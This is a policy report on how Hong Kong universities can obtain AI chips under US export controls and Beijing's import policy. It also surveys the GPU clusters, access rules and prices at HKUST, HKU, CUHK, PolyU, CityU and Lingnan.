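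The H20 is unusual because its restriction comes from a letter to Nvidia rather than from the published thresholds. Such a letter binds the company that receives it. A Hong Kong distributor with H20s already in stock may therefore be free to sell them to a university if no other rule applies and the distributor has not received its own letter. A cautious supplier would ask BIS first.

The RTX Pro 5500 is the card a Hong Kong lab can most plausibly order through normal channels. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or around $12,000 each, which an ordinary research grant could cover. Compliance depends on a card's specifications,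 so a university should ask the supplier for the classification of the exact model it is buying.

The 2023 rule generally leaves out gaming cards and other chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 5090 exceeds this limit, and Nvidia produced a slower version, the RTX 5090 D, for the Chinese market. BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for faster cards that are not meant for data centers. The exporter notifies BIS 25 days in advance and can ship without a license if BIS raises no objection. A university could in principle get RTX 5090s this way, but someone in the supply chain has to file the notice, and a distributor selling a handful of cards has little reason to do so.

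### Did the November 2026 rule change any of this?

The January policy appears to remain in force after the rule of November 19, 2026, which is mainly about data centers that sell computing power to Chinese companies. Neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes any revision to the treatment of the H200. But the November rule does amend the two parts of the regulations that contain the January policy and its certifications, so an exporter applying now would need to work from the amended text, not the version BIS published in January.

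Some other changes make indirect purchases harder. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies there. Distributors in Singapore and Malaysia, which are natural suppliers for Hong Kong, will have fewer of these chips in stock. Even before November, these distributors needed a license to send an H100 on to Hong Kong.

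The rule also removes several license exceptions that the Biden administration created in January 2025. This does not affect Hong Kong universities, because those exceptions did not cover buyers in D:5 countries. The exception for gaming cards is separate and dates from 2023.

### Who the buyer is and what it does

The best-known restriction based on the buyer is the Entity List, BIS's list of organizations it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. To supply many of them, an exporter needs a license for anything subject to the regulations, even an ordinary laptop. As of December 2026, no public report places any of Hong Kong's eight publicly funded universities on the list. BIS adds names several times a year, so suppliers have to check the current version before each sale.

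In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would extend these restrictions to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed organizations. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. A public university has no shareholders, so the rule would not apply to it directly. But the rule could affect a joint venture between a university and a listed company, or a distributor with a listed owner.

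Restrictions on military end users depend on what an organization does, whether or not BIS has listed it. The term "military end user" covers armed forces, police, and anyone whose activities are intended to support military uses. A university department that designs drone guidance for the Chinese military would probably qualify, and an exporter might not know whether that department shares a computing cluster with civilian computer scientists.

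C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* shows how American investigators look at such links. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that mainland universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American chips, worth about $1.7 million. Unauthorized local resellers often handled the sales, and the chips were often part of larger orders. The report lists only mainland cities and names no Hong Kong institution.

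C4ADS argues that universities use their academic status to justify imports and obscure military ties, but its published examples support this only weakly. It bases its concern about Peking University on "indirect ties" to the defense industry, and its concern about Shanghai Maritime University on past work for an institute that a state shipbuilder ultimately owns. The 56 chips would fill seven ordinary AI servers. Still, many Hong Kong universities have mainland research partners, and an American exporter who applies the same standard could find similar links for most of them.

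Under a separate rule from October 2022, exporters need a license for many chips, including some outside entry 3A090, if they know the chips will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a machine that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations. A university would need about 2,000 workstation cards, each performing 100 trillion 32-bit operations a second, to reach the 32-bit threshold. A single laboratory's cluster would fall far short, but a large shared facility might come close.

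### Has any Hong Kong university received a license?

There is no publicly known license for a Hong Kong university to receive an advanced AI chip. This is weak evidence that none exists, because US law generally keeps license applications confidential. The publicly known approvals are for companies. By May 2026, the United States had approved ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne.

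BIS expected the January policy to bring about 100 additional applications a year for China and Macau together. At that rate, most would probably be for large commercial orders. Certifying supply, arranging tests and documenting users takes about as much work for eight chips as for 8,000, so an exporter has far more reason to do it for an internet company. A group of universities could improve its chances by ordering together, but it would then have to account for the users at every member institution.

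A Hong Kong university is at least easy to verify, and an AI safety group can describe a civilian purpose in detail. But the rule gives no preference to academic or safety research, and BIS has not said how much weight it would give such a purpose.

### Chips that a university already owns

US export controls apply to shipments and transfers, and generally do not require an owner to switch off a lawfully acquired chip. A Hong Kong lab that bought A100s before the letter of August 2022, or H800s before October 2023, can keep running them and use them for new projects, unless the terms of sale or a license prohibit it.

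BIS has confirmed something similar for data-center operators, though not for universities. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, restates the license requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries. It adds that, "until further notice", the guidance does not require genuine data-center operators who otherwise comply with the regulations to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips.

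The regulations forbid anyone to buy, use, store or service an item that they know was exported illegally. A university that bought an H100 server from a reseller and later learned that it had been smuggled could not simply keep using it. BIS also treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, so the university should ask for proof of the chips' export history before paying.

A university that lawfully owns controlled hardware still faces limits on moving it. BIS would presumably refuse a license to sell or give a controlled server to another institution. This probably includes a transfer from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology to its sister university in Guangzhou, which is a separate legal entity. Repairs can also require a license. A technician can replace a fan or power supply on site, but if a failed A100 has to be sent abroad for replacement, the replacement is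 a new shipment, and the supplier needs a license or one of the few exceptions that still cover these chips.

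## What do Beijing's import policy and Chinese-made chips mean for Hong Kong?

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, but the city lies outside the mainland's customs border. By November 2026 about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were stored in the city, because the United States had licensed sales to certain Chinese companies and Beijing would not let most of the chips into the mainland. No Hong Kong university is publicly known to have received any of them. Universities could use Chinese-made chips instead, but these require changes to research software and carry a legal risk under US rules.

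### How the chips came to be stuck in Hong Kong

Hong Kong runs its own customs, so a chip imported there goes through mainland customs only if someone sends it on to the mainland. More than half of China's chip imports pass through Hong Kong, about $124 billion worth between January and May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

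Beijing was discouraging purchases from Nvidia before Washington allowed H200 sales. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). In January 2026, as BIS made H200 licenses possible, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, TRT World reported. About two weeks later, Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy a total of more than 400,000 H200s, compared with the roughly two million that Chinese companies had ordered.

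Few chips arrived in the following months. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that "very few" had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. By November, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small quantities had entered by indirect routes. Beijing still had not approved large-scale imports.

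Reuters based its figure of 600,000 on two people familiar with the matter, and Nvidia did not respond to its request for comment. The figure is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony four months earlier, unless most of the chips arrived after mid-July or Kessler was not counting chips that Nvidia had not yet delivered to customers. It is compatible with the US licenses, because about ten approved companies with a reported cap of 75,000 chips each could buy 750,000.

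Beijing is trying to protect its chipmakers without holding back its AI companies. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in Chinese media over whether to buy H200s for faster progress now or refuse them for long-term independence. The policy so far is a compromise. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, reports that Beijing lets a few important AI developers buy the chip while directing technology companies and data centers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon.

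### Using the chips without taking them to the mainland

The Financial Times also reported in August that Chinese regulators had told companies they could send H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, the Jerusalem Post's retelling of the Financial Times account, adds that the US licenses cover use in Hong Kong. Engineers on the mainland can then use the chips remotely.

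Companies have far more chips on order than they can run in Hong Kong. The city's limited data-center capacity and power could make it difficult to deploy large numbers of H200s, according to *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026). A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need roughly 750 megawatts, before cooling. Hong Kong's data centers used 7,131 terajoules of electricity in 2023, according to The Green Earth, a local environmental group. That is an average of about 226 megawatts, less than a third of what the chips would need.

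The Hong Kong government does not accept that electricity will hold the sector back. In *Electricity power planning for Northern Metropolis*, an April 2026 reply to a legislator, officials pointed out that the city's two power companies are obliged to meet demand, including from technology businesses. RTHK's *CLP powers up in laying Northern Metropolis groundwork* (2026) reports that one of them, CLP, expects three new substations to cover the Northern Metropolis, a development area near the mainland border, for the next decade.

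These assurances mostly concern future sites. The property consultancy CBRE expects limits on land, power and room for expansion to be a growing problem in the established data-center districts of Tseung Kwan O, Tsuen Wan and Kwai Chung. The largest planned alternative is at Sandy Ridge, in the Northern Metropolis, where construction began in March 2026. It will open in 2029 and should supply 180,000 petaflops by 2032, according to the Hong Kong government's *Enhancing Hong Kong's computing power to dovetail with National 15th Five-Year Plan*. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, roughly what one H200 can do with 16-bit numbers.

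Hong Kong's computing facilities together provided 5,000 petaflops in June 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Background brief on the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026). If that figure also refers to 16-bit numbers, the chips in storage could provide about 120 times as much computing power as those facilities.

### Does any of this help universities?

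There is no public evidence that a Hong Kong university has bought, borrowed or rented any of these H200s. The buyers named in news reports are large mainland companies. The United States has also approved a few distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn, but they supply approved customers and could not sell a stockpiled chip to a university without a new license.

The permissions that each kind of buyer needs are as follows:

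| Buyer and place of use | US permission | Chinese permission |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland company, on the mainland | License covering the company | Approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and customs clearance |
| Mainland company, in Hong Kong | License covering the company and use in Hong Kong | Regulators have reportedly told companies they may do this |
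| Hong Kong university, in Hong Kong | License covering the university | No known requirement from Beijing |

In January 2026, Beijing told some technology companies to buy H200s only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to *Confusion mounts as China issues vague rules on Nvidia H200 imports* (Çelebi, 2026). This suggests that Beijing has little objection to academic use. But a Hong Kong university doesn't need the exception, because its chips would never cross the mainland border. It lacks a US license. If Beijing lifted its import limits, the chips would go to the mainland companies that ordered them.

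Power would not be much of an obstacle for a university either. A cluster of 64 H200s would draw about 80 kilowatts. A campus machine room may need new cooling to handle that, but the load would hardly affect the city's grid. Even one thousandth of the stockpile, 600 chips, would fill 75 servers, or about nine for each of the eight publicly funded universities.

Mainland companies that install H200s in Hong Kong could in theory rent spare computing time to local researchers, if the US license allowed it. No public report describes such an offer, and these companies are short of computing power themselves. The Sandy Ridge operator will allocate capacity according to its business plan and market demand, so universities may have to compete with commercial customers.

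The stockpile could even make things harder for universities. By the end of October 2026, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That price creates a strong incentive to smuggle chips out of Hong Kong and gives American suppliers more reason to be cautious about any order from the city.

### Do Beijing's limits on foreign chips apply in Hong Kong?

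In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. This requirement does not appear to apply to Hong Kong's public universities. Mainland rules generally do not apply in the city unless Beijing extends them through the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, or the city adopts its own version. The Hong Kong government also funds its universities and research facilities from its own budget.

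Cyberport, a technology park owned by the Hong Kong government, opened its AI Supercomputing Centre in late 2024 with Nvidia H800s. If the August reports are accurate, mainland regulators treat Hong Kong as a place where companies can run foreign chips that Beijing doesn't want on the mainland.

Several Hong Kong universities have sister campuses in Guangdong, the neighboring mainland province, and those campuses fall under mainland rules. A joint project that uses mainland state money for servers in Guangzhou or Shenzhen could therefore have to use Chinese chips. In Hong Kong, Beijing is more likely to exert influence through policy. The city's officials say they are aligning their technology plans with the national five-year plan, which could lead them to favor Chinese hardware in future projects without any legal duty to do so.

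### Chinese-made chips in Hong Kong facilities

Two government-backed organizations have already moved toward using Chinese-made chips. In 2025 Cyberport tested processors from four Chinese chipmakers and considered buying some to reduce its reliance on Nvidia, according to Asia Business Outlook. Cyberport planned to expand its computing center from 1,300 to 3,000 petaflops by the end of that year. The center had reached 3,000 by June 2026, but the Legislative Council brief does not specify which chips provided the increase.

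The larger project is a data center that the Hong Kong Science and Technology Parks Corporation (HKSTP), which runs the city's Science Park, is building with SenseTime, an AI company founded in Hong Kong. It will use Chinese-made GPUs, and the partners aim to reach 40,000 petaflops before 2030, as HKSTP (2026) announced in June. They planned to finish the first phase by the end of 2026 and the second in 2028, according to The Standard's *HKSTP and SenseTime forge alliance*. HKSTP describes the center as a service for enterprises. If universities can use it too, it could offer them far more computing power than the city has now, without anyone needing an export license for Nvidia chips.

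### How good are the chips?

Chinese chips look better in their specifications than in most accounts of their use. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910C could perform about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, or four-fifths of the H100's. It put the chip's memory at 128 gigabytes, more than the H100 has. The 910C is no longer Huawei's newest design, but with that much memory it can hold models large enough to be useful for safety research.

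Tom's Hardware's *Beijing reportedly limiting H200 purchases to those with special circumstances*, from January 2026, is less favorable, reporting that Chinese chips could allegedly match Nvidia's H20 but did not come close to the H200 in power and efficiency. On paper, though, the 910C is about five times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic. Software may explain part of the difference, since it determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed a program gets. Asia Business Outlook mentions benchmarks in which Chinese GPUs beat Nvidia's, but its example is flood modeling, which is weak evidence of how they perform on language models.

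Prices are harder to compare because suppliers rarely publish them. In May 2024 Reuters reported that mainland distributors were selling servers with eight Ascend 910Bs, the 910C's predecessor, for 1.3 to 1.5 million yuan (about $180,000 to $210,000). That is a quarter or less of the unofficial mainland price for an H200 server in October 2026, but the H200 is a much faster chip and the two prices are more than two years apart. A Hong Kong laboratory would also have to budget for the time its researchers spend on software.

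### Moving research code off Nvidia's software

Most AI research code depends on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Researchers seldom write CUDA code themselves and instead use PyTorch, a library that turns instructions such as "multiply these two matrices" into calls to Nvidia's software. Huawei has its own platform, CANN, and an adapter that connects it to PyTorch. For a simple program, moving to Huawei's Ascend chips may require only installing the adapter and changing the device name in the code.

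Code that bypasses PyTorch's standard operations is harder to move to Ascend. Many projects use kernels, small programs written for a particular kind of chip, to speed up attention (the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones) or to store weights at lower precision. A kernel written for Nvidia chips will not run on Ascend, so the researcher has to find a replacement, write one, or use a slower standard operation.

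How much work a safety lab needs to do to use Ascend chips depends on the experiment. Running a popular open-weight model and counting refusals should be fairly easy, since developers have already adapted common software to Ascend. Recording activations is also manageable if the code uses ordinary PyTorch. A gradient-based jailbreak search may run correctly but too slowly to be practical until someone tunes it. Small differences in arithmetic between chips can also change which tokens the search selects, so a group reproducing a published attack may get a different string.

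Training is the hardest task for Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia for training. Huawei has trained large models on Ascend, including one with 135 billion parameters, but it had its own engineers and thousands of chips. Abdullahi argues in *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* that training the most advanced models still requires Nvidia's software and chip-to-chip links. A university group fine-tuning a small model has an easier task, but it may have only one or two students to fix problems.

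### US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

A university that buys Chinese chips is still subject to US export law. On May 13, 2025, BIS issued guidance on Chinese chips that meet the thresholds in entry 3A090, naming the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It argued that the chips' makers had probably used American technology or equipment without the required license. BIS therefore warned that using these chips could violate the same rule that covers smuggled Nvidia servers. It had initially asserted that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US controls, but soon replaced that wording with a warning about the risks.

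The guidance exempts people who obtain a chip solely to analyze or evaluate its technical capabilities. A computer engineering group measuring an Ascend's speed might qualify, but a safety group using one to test language models probably would not. The guidance appears to remain in place as of December 2026.

BIS has little direct power over a university in Hong Kong, and it is not publicly known to have penalized any university for using Ascend chips. But it could add a university to the Entity List, which would affect every department. Researchers would also find it hard to hide their use of the chips, because AI papers usually state the hardware used. American coauthors would face a more immediate risk, since US authorities can fine or prosecute them at home.

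China's commerce ministry responded to the US measures in May 2025 by warning that anyone who helped carry them out might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In 2021 Beijing shelved a plan to extend that law to Hong Kong, so the warning matters more for the universities' mainland campuses than for their Hong Kong ones.

The 2025 guidance does not cover Chinese chips below the 3A090 thresholds, so a university could reduce its risk under US export rules by choosing them. It would still have to check who made them, because BIS has separate rules for chips of any speed from certain companies on the Entity List, including Huawei. These weaker chips would also compete with Nvidia's export-compliant workstation cards, which run existing CUDA code without changes.

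## What AI computers do Hong Kong universities own?

The largest publicly known AI computer at a Hong Kong university is the SuperPOD at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), which has 440 Nvidia H800 chips. The other universities' central clusters are mostly smaller or older, and several still rely on the V100, a chip Nvidia released in 2017. Departments and individual labs also own servers, often with gaming or workstation cards, but nobody publishes a full count.

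### The HKUST SuperPOD

Nvidia sells ready-made clusters of its AI servers under the name SuperPOD. HKUST lists 55 nodes in its SuperPOD, with eight H800s each. Each H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, or 640 gigabytes per node and about 35 terabytes across the cluster. The nodes share 500 terabytes of fast storage. That would hold about 60 of the recordings described earlier, each containing one layer's activations for a billion tokens, but all projects on the machine share the space.

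Each node has eight network connections to other nodes, one for each GPU, and each connection carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second in each direction. Inside a node, an H800 can send four times as much, 200 gigabytes a second, to the other GPUs. That gap is small for a campus computer, so researchers can train one model across many nodes without leaving the processors idle most of the time.

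HKUST's performance figures overstate the cluster's ordinary speed. The university lists 448 petaflops for TF32, a reduced-precision format that Nvidia offers in place of full 32-bit numbers. This matches 448 GPUs at one petaflop each, but the cluster's 55 nodes hold only 440. The figure also assumes the "sparse" mode, which BIS leaves out when it calculates TPP. Without that mode, an H800 performs about 495 trillion TF32 operations a second, so the whole cluster reaches about 218 petaflops. It reaches about 435 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, which most AI training uses, but real programs get only part of that.

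HKUST also expects the machine to complete tasks "like GPT-3 training within an hour". Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Even running constantly at its theoretical maximum of 435 petaflops, the SuperPOD would need more than eight days.

HKUST could buy H800s because suppliers needed no US license for them until October 23, 2023. HKUST's *Events & Accomplishments* mentions the acquisition, but no delivery date is publicly known. HKUST held its first briefing for users on January 11, 2024, less than three months after the cutoff, according to its *SuperPOD Announcements and Training*. Since a cluster of this size takes time to order and install, HKUST most likely received the chips before the cutoff.

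### How HKUST shares out the SuperPOD

HKUST first ran the cluster as a free pilot. Until June 2024, it admitted faculty members with "strategic project proposals" and undergraduates in an AI research program. An early version of HKUST's *Slurm Partition and Resource Quota* assigns 52 nodes to research projects, two to students and one to testing code. Each project got eight GPUs by default, and each student could use at most one, in some cases only part of one.

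The SuperPOD's free trial ended on July 31, 2024, and charging began on August 16, as Wong announced in *End of HKUST SuperPOD free trial period* (2024). Any faculty member can now apply as a principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project and is responsible for its spending. Students must get access through their project's principal investigator. Instructors can also use the machine for courses if they pay for it.

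Users submit a job to a scheduling program called Slurm, stating how many GPUs they need, and Slurm starts the job when enough GPUs are free. Under the current rules in HKUST's *Slurm Partition and Resource Quota*, the main queue accepts jobs of one to 96 GPUs, and 96 is also the most that one account can use. A job can run for up to three days, and a user can have eight jobs running at once. The largest permitted job can therefore use 22 percent of the cluster for three days, or 6,912 GPU-hours. For a longer training run, users must save their progress and join the queue again.

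The program gives higher priority to jobs that have waited longer, jobs that need more GPUs, and projects that have recently used less than their share. Large jobs get priority because enough chips might otherwise never be free at the same moment. A safety group with a small experiment to run before a conference deadline may therefore wait behind a large training run, although a single GPU is usually easier to find than 64.

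Some nodes are reserved for particular projects, so the main queue never has all 440 GPUs available. In August 2025 HKUST opened a second queue that runs jobs on reserved nodes while their holders are not using them. *Pre-emptable Queue and Partition Changes* (Cheng, 2025) recommends it for prototypes, tests and other work that can survive an interruption. At first, the scheduling program could cancel a job there after 15 minutes if the holder wanted the GPUs back. HKUST extended this to one hour from January 2026. Counting a model's refusals over thousands of prompts suits this queue, since a researcher can split the prompts into batches and resubmit any that the program cancels.

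### What the SuperPOD costs its users

HKUST charges for both the main queue and the interruptible one. It says the fees are meant to cover capital and running costs and to discourage waste. The price per GPU-hour is behind a staff login, but the university has published its discounts. Under Cheng's *Subsidy Program for HKUST SuperPOD* (2025), projects could get up to 70 percent off between February and July 2025, or up to 80 percent if they committed to using a dedicated block of the machine.

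The university offered those discounts to encourage researchers to use the cluster. By December 2025 demand was high, and Cheng's *HKUST SuperPOD Subsidy and Preempt Partition Update Effective Jan 2026* (2025) cited "continued high utilization" as the reason for new arrangements. The subsidy rate since then is not public. Cheng's *Subsidy Extension for HKUST SuperPOD and HPC4* (2026) continues the program until December 31, 2026, so research groups cannot yet tell from public information what experiments in 2027 will cost.

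### The other central clusters

HKUST runs a second cluster, HPC4, for work that does not need the SuperPOD. It opened in October 2024, and HKUST lists 140 GPUs of four types in it. Nvidia released three of the types, the L20, the RTX 4090D and the RTX 5880 Ada, after the October 2023 rule and designed them to stay within its limits. The cards each have 24 or 48 gigabytes of memory. HKUST's *Slurm Partitions, QoS and Resource Limits* allows a user eight to 16 GPUs, depending on the type, for up to 72 hours. HKUST began charging in March 2025, and *HKUST HPC4 Subsidy Adjustment* (Cheng, 2025) raised the subsidy to 70 percent from January 2026.

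The University of Hong Kong (HKU) has more GPUs in its central cluster than HKUST has in HPC4. HKU's *HPC2021 System* gives a total of 168, though its figures for individual nodes add up to 169. The largest group is 100 L40S cards, which have 48 gigabytes of memory each and no fast direct links between cards. They suit many small jobs better than one large training run. HKU also operates AI-Research, a single Nvidia server with eight A100s that do have fast links. These are the 40-gigabyte version, so the server has half the GPU memory of one SuperPOD node. Like HKUST, HKU gives access to these GPUs through a job queue.

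The central cluster at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) is mainly for conventional scientific computing. CUHK lists 12 V100 GPUs and two P100s from the previous generation. The leader of an ongoing research project has to apply for a subscription to use them.

City University of Hong Kong (CityU) launched its cluster, Burgundy, in September 2020. ITPro's *HPE boosts Hong Kong university research with new HPC cluster* listed 56 V100 GPUs and eight 80-gigabyte A100s. By August 2024, the university had expanded Burgundy to more than 100 GPUs, including A40s, according to CityU's *Centralised High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2024), which describes the cluster as open to staff and students.

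The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU) is the only one of these universities with a publicly known hourly price for GPU use. PolyU's *Charging Model* sets it at HK$2.2 (about $0.28) per GPU for its own staff and students, so running eight GPUs for three days would cost HK$1,267. Each principal investigator gets HK$5,000 of free use a year, which covers about 2,270 GPU-hours, and newly appointed assistant professors pay nothing in their first year. Researchers from Hong Kong's other publicly funded universities pay twice the internal rate, and companies with no PolyU partner pay ten times as much.

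These prices may be out of date. PolyU set the hourly rates in 2023 and still listed them for the financial year that ended in June 2026, but its *University Research Facility in Big Data Analytics (UBDA)* describes subscriptions starting at HK$1,500 a quarter. The basic plan covers a cluster from 2018. PolyU also offers virtual machines with whole GPU cards reserved for one user at a time, which gives researchers more freedom to install software than a shared queue does. PolyU contrasts the facility with H800 SuperPODs, which it describes as "optimized for large-scale AI".

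Lingnan University, a liberal arts university, opened a data center in February 2025. It provides about 6,000 teraflops (6 petaflops), according to *Lingnan University's computing data center completes first phase* (Hu, 2025). Six H800s could match that using 16-bit numbers. If Lingnan's figure is for 64-bit numbers, which supercomputer rankings use, the center is considerably larger than this comparison suggests.

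The table covers the main shared systems at six universities. "Not published" means no public figure is known, though the university may give one to its own staff.

| System | GPUs | Who may use it | Job limits | Charges | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKUST SuperPOD | 440 H800 | Faculty members and their project teams | 96 GPUs per account; 3 days | Yes; rate not published; subsidy until December 31, 2026 | May to July 2026 |
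| HKUST HPC4 | 60 A30, 48 RTX 5880 Ada, 20 L20, 12 RTX 4090D | Faculty members and their project teams | 8 to 16 GPUs per user on most types; 3 days | Yes; rate not published; subsidy until December 31, 2026 | August 2026 |
| HKU HPC2021 | 100 L40S, 40 V100, 28 L40, 1 L20 | HKU researchers; owners have priority on some nodes | Not published | Not published | April 2026 |
| HKU AI-Research | 8 A100 (40 GB) | HKU researchers | GPU and time limits not published | Not published | August 2026 |
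| HKU computer science, research cluster | H800s; number not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | June 2025 |
| HKU computer science, teaching farm | Over 300 mid-range cards, such as the RTX 4080 Super | Members of the computing school; students on certain courses | 2 GPUs per user; 18 hours interactive, 7 days for other jobs | Not published | June 2025 |
| CUHK Central Cluster | 12 V100, 2 P100 | Leaders of ongoing research projects | Not published | Subscription; price not published | May 2026 |
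| PolyU University Centre for AI Computing | Not published | PolyU staff and students; outsiders at higher rates | Not published | HK$2.2 per GPU-hour internally, or a subscription | 2025–26 |
| CityU Burgundy | Over 100 V100, A100 and A40 | Staff and students | Not published | Not published | August 2024 |
| Hong Kong Baptist University | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | December 2026 |

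With few exceptions, each university keeps its machines for its own members and their collaborators. The mainland campuses also restrict access. For example, HKUST(GZ), the sister university in Guangzhou, limits its clusters to its own faculty and students.

### Machines that departments and labs own

Researchers also use hardware outside the central clusters. HKU's computer science department has its own cluster of H800s, connected at 400 gigabits a second like those in the SuperPOD. HKU's *Facilities & Resources* says that the cluster supports work on large language models but does not give the number of chips. This may be the most useful hardware on campus for a safety group. HKU separately describes a GPU farm for research, open to staff and research students of the School of Computing and Data Science, which may be the same machine.

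The department's teaching GPU farm consists mostly of gaming cards. A student gets one GPU for six hours by default. The RTX 4080 Super has 16 gigabytes of memory, so a 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes and leaves little room for anything else. For larger jobs, HKU has a small number of RTX 3090s with 24 gigabytes each, linked in pairs.

Research groups can own more GPUs than their university's central service does. CUHK's central cluster has 14 GPUs today, while a user guide that jiangsutx posted around 2019 describes what appears to be one CUHK group's cluster, with 88 GPUs in 14 nodes. Other CUHK servers are smaller. CUHK's *GCNI Computing Core Facility*, which serves a neuroscience institute, has a machine with eight RTX 6000 Ada workstation cards, and CUHK's *GPU and HPC servers* lists a mathematics server with four GTX 1080 Ti gaming cards.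 At HKU, the radiology department took over three servers with four V100s each in February 2020, according to HKU's *GPU Cluster*.

Labs buy their own machines so they don't have to queue or pay by the hour and can leave an experiment running for weeks. Gaming cards also cost far less than data-center chips of similar speed, but they have less memory and slower connections to one another. A lab's server sits idle whenever the lab has nothing to run.

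Some universities try to combine private ownership with shared use. At HKU, a researcher or department can pay for a node that the university houses in the central cluster. The owner's jobs run first, and others can use the node when it is idle. The 29 L40 and L20 cards in HPC2021 belong to these owners. HKUST lets faculty members add servers to HPC4 on a similar basis, and PolyU houses and monitors researchers' own servers for free.

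Because much of this hardware is private, the universities' published totals understate what researchers have. The totals are also a poor guide to what a particular safety group can use. A doctoral student at CUHK whose supervisor owns a well-equipped server may have more computing power available than one at HKUST whose supervisor has no budget for the SuperPOD.

### What happens as the machines get older

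The oldest chips still work but are losing software support. Version 13 of Nvidia's CUDA software, released in August 2025, does not support the V100, P100 or GTX 1080 Ti. Labs can stay on an earlier version, but they will find it increasingly hard to run new research code. The V100 also lacks hardware for bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most developers use for open-weight models. Researchers can convert a model to the V100's own 16-bit format, but its narrower range of values makes some models fail. They can also use 32 bits, which doubles the memory needed.

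US rules only partly explain why these chips are still in service. HKUST bought newer chips in large numbers while it still could, but CUHK's central service kept its V100s. Budgets and priorities presumably explain much of the difference.

For the newer clusters, the harder problem is replacing GPUs that fail. If 2 percent of the SuperPOD's GPUs failed each year, HKUST would lose about nine a year, slightly more than a full node. BIS would probably refuse a license for new H800s from abroad, but HKUST can move working GPUs from a damaged node to another. That should not count as an in-country transfer, because the user and the use stay the same. With 55 nodes, the SuperPOD can shrink slowly in this way for years. HKU's AI-Research server has no second node to take parts from, so it would lose an eighth of its capacity if one A100 failed.

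Heat and power problems can also shut down a cluster whose chips are working. HKUST moved the SuperPOD back to campus in October 2024 and resumed service on October 31. It shut the machine down after a fire alarm the next day and again on November 25 because of an air-cooling fault.

When a whole cluster wears out, the university has to choose between applying for a license to buy advanced chips and buying weaker ones. The H200 is the obvious successor to the H800, and BIS reviews license applications for it case by case. At the earlier example price of $30,000 each, 440 H200s would cost $13.2 million, plus $3.3 million in US tariffs.

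In August 2025 HKUST expanded its HPC4 cluster with GPUs that are easier for a university to buy. It added 48 RTX 5880 Ada cards in eight nodes, as Cheng announced in *New Nvidia RTX5880 GPU Nodes Now Available in HPC4 Cluster* (2025). This is the only known addition of GPUs to the clusters in the table during 2025 or 2026. Each new node has 288 gigabytes of GPU memory, less than half as much as a SuperPOD node. The cards have no direct links and exchange data through the server's general-purpose connections, at about 32 gigabytes a second each way instead of 200. They work well for many separate tests on small models, but would spend much of their time waiting for data during full fine-tuning of a large model.

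Computer science at HKU has made similar upgrades with gaming cards. It once had a farm of 84 GTX 1080 Ti and 16 RTX 3090 cards and another of 100 RTX 2080 Ti cards. The second farm now uses the RTX 4080 series. Each generation is much faster than the last, but memory has grown only from 11 gigabytes on the GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti to 16 on the RTX 4080 Super. Such upgrades let a lab run more experiments in a day, but not on much larger models.

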